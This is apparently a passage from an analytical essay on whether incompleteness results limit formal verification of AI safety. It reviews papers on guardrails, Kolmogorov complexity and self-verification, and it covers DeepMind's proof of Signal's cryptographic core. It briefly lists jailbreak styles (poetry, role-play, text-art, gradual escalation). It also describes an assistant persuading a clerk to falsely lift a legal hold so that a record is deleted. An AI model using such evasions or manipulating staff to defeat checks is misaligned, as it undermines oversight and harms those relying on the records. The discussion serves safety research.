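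The theorem is more relevant to a system that can rewrite every line, including the check. Its developers need a new proof for each version. Gumbau Mezquita objects that developers cannot recompute a certificate before the change, so the new system would act for a while without one. But the new version exists as code before anyone runs it, so its developers can demand a proof first. Engineers already do something similar for ordinary software. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about one component of the Signal messaging software. These proofs run automatically when engineers change the code and flag any change that breaks an expected property.

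He also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. To audit a general system, the supervisor would have to be general too, and would need a supervisor of its own. He overlooks that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The first system can supply a proof that its next version is safe, and a program as small as HOL Light's 400-line kernel can check it. The regress argument is stronger against supervisors that must judge behaviour without a proof.

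### Guardrails and compressibility

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers the guardrails that block prompts a provider's policy forbids. It treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a claim only if it comes with a valid proof. It assumes there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since putting a harmless sentence in front of one gives a longer one. The theorem states that for every such checker, there is a true claim it never accepts, whatever proof someone offers. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

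The true claim in the proof is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". The length of the shortest program that outputs a string *x* is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a sound theory cannot prove K(x) > n for any *x* once *n* is large enough:

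1. Suppose the theory proves "K(x) > n" for some *x*.
2. A program can search through all proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form, and then print that *x*.
3. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits.
4. So K(x) is less than *n*, and the theory has proved a falsehood.

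A guardrail can block a prompt without measuring how compressible it is. For example, a filter can block every prompt containing the word "bomb", however complex the rest of the prompt is. A guardrail can also be complete, meaning that it blocks every forbidden prompt. A chatbot that answers only 100 approved questions does this, but few people would find it useful.

The proof also has a problem with its search, which goes through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length. This requires a program that can tell which prompts are forbidden, and such a program would be the perfect filter that the conclusion rules out. The search could go through all prompts instead, but then the argument would not depend on the policy.

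A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Only finitely many prompts are then possible, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test them all, but that is because there are too many prompts, not because of incompleteness.

The record of successful attacks supports the conclusion much better than the theorem does. Vassilev lists attacks that disguise a harmful request as poetry, role-play or a picture made of text characters, or that build up to it over a long conversation. He also cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. His advice is to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy, which makes sense even without the theorem.

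*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies Chaitin's argument to single actions. A string *x* records an input, the system's output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The paper assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of the strings of that length comply, which implies that some compliant strings have very high Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). The theorem states that if a theory is sound and a program can list its proofs, then it proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once *n* is large enough. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above any given level of complexity.

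The conclusion leaves out the condition "K(x) > n". Chaitin's theorem already makes that condition unprovable on its own, whatever P is, but a verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose the first bit of x shows whether a record is under hold, the second shows whether the assistant deletes it, and the next million bits hold the record's contents. R2 forbids only one of the four combinations of the first two bits, so three-quarters of all such strings comply, and the paper's assumption holds. Some of the compliant strings are almost as complex as a string of that length can be, yet a verifier can certify that each one complies by reading its first two bits.

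Hasan recommends that every output carry its own proof of compliance. This is a sensible design, but it works only if such proofs exist, and Hasan concludes that some compliant outputs have none.

### An agent's estimate of its own foresight

Abhisek Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an agent measures the starting state with an error ε, its predictions stay within a tolerance δ for roughly

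T = (1/λ) · log(δ / Cε)

steps, where λ measures how fast errors grow and C is a constant. More precise measurements help surprisingly little. If errors double at each step, measuring ten times more precisely adds only about 3.3 steps.

The paper's main proposition is that a consistent agent whose reasoning a program can carry out cannot compute its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. To do so, it would have to decide, for every number of steps, whether its predictions stay within a given tolerance from every starting point. Ganguly relates this to the halting problem, but only sketches a proof and claims no new incompleteness results. The paper suggests that self-verification inevitably degrades over long horizons, even in highly capable systems.

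Even if the proposition is true, it concerns *arbitrary* environments, and the horizon in a particular one can be easy to find. For example, one chaotic system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time. An agent that knows the first 20 binary digits of the starting number has an initial error below 2⁻²⁰. The error doubles at each step, so the agent's predictions are sure to stay within 1/16 of the true value for 16 steps, but not for 17.

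Many safety proofs also don't require prediction. For example, the program `respond` keeps held records no matter what requests arrive. The limit matters more when safety depends on distant consequences, such as the effects of an economic policy ten years later.

### Artemov's claim that no logical barrier remains

Artemov, by contrast, argues that PA's selector proof of its own consistency removes the supposed logical barrier to systems that verify themselves, leaving only the challenges of engineering, alignment and formal verification. He thinks the proof also undercuts the argument, associated with J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, that human minds have an advantage over machines because a consistent machine cannot establish its own consistency. He sees a practical benefit too, since users could check one finite certificate instead of trusting infinitely many derivations.

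But inconsistent theories have selector proofs of the same form, so a user could check every line of the certificate without learning whether the theory is consistent. Even if the user knew that the logic was consistent, the specification could still be wrong. If a drafter ranked the rule about deletion requests above the rule about legal holds, a developer could prove in a reliable logic that the assistant follows the ranked rules, and the assistant would still destroy evidence when asked to delete it. Artemov is right that Gödel's second theorem does not prevent people from verifying AI systems, but selector proofs aren't needed to show this, because people can prove a program correct in Lean without proving Lean's consistency within Lean.

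### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind gave an example of such a proof on 10 November 2026. Its AlphaProof Code system verified the cryptographic core of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proof covers the compiled program for Arm processors, so users don't have to trust the compiler. AI agents first described in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and system calls work. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million lines connecting it to the individual instructions.

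ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine, and Lean checked the rest automatically. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that earlier verification of parts of Signal's code made the work faster.

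The researchers also tested whether the system could tell sound code from flawed code. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that older versions with known flaws could not be verified. That alone would be weak evidence, because attempts to prove true statements can also fail. ETV Bharat describes a stronger result, in which the researchers put two old bugs back into the code and the system *proved* each version insecure.

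The proof still depends on assumptions. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that users have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the security goals and describe the machine, or roughly one line for every 250 lines of proof. The proof covers how two people establish a shared secret and how their keys change during a conversation, but it assumes that the low-level cryptographic components are secure. It doesn't cover the rest of the app, so, as Tom's Hardware notes, it probably wouldn't reveal malicious code there that copied messages.

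The cost of such proofs is falling. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code. DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs and concluded, according to Tom's Hardware, that deciding what to prove is the hard question once proofs become cheap.

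### Systems that learn and act in the world

That question is much harder for a language model than for Signal. Cryptographers have exact definitions of confidentiality and authentication, but nobody has a formula for "misleads the user" or "helps someone plan an attack". Without one, a developer can't state the theorem to prove or write a check like the one that made `respond` safe.

Training creates another difficulty because nobody writes the billions of numbers in a neural network, whereas the author of `respond` chose each line with the proof in mind. Once training stops, the network is a single fixed program, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about it, though a proof of manageable length may not exist. If the network keeps learning, a proof that relies on its exact numbers may no longer apply after the next update. A proof about the check around the network remains valid as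 long as the network cannot alter the check.

A proof also covers only what its assumptions describe. The proof about `respond` assumes that `hold` is true whenever a record is under legal hold, and that `model` can affect the archive only by returning a plan. Suppose the assistant also writes messages to staff, and one message persuades a clerk to mark a hold as lifted when it isn't. The program then deletes the record without violating the theorem, because `hold` is false. The developer could add the clerk to the description of the archive, but would then have to state formally what could persuade the clerk.
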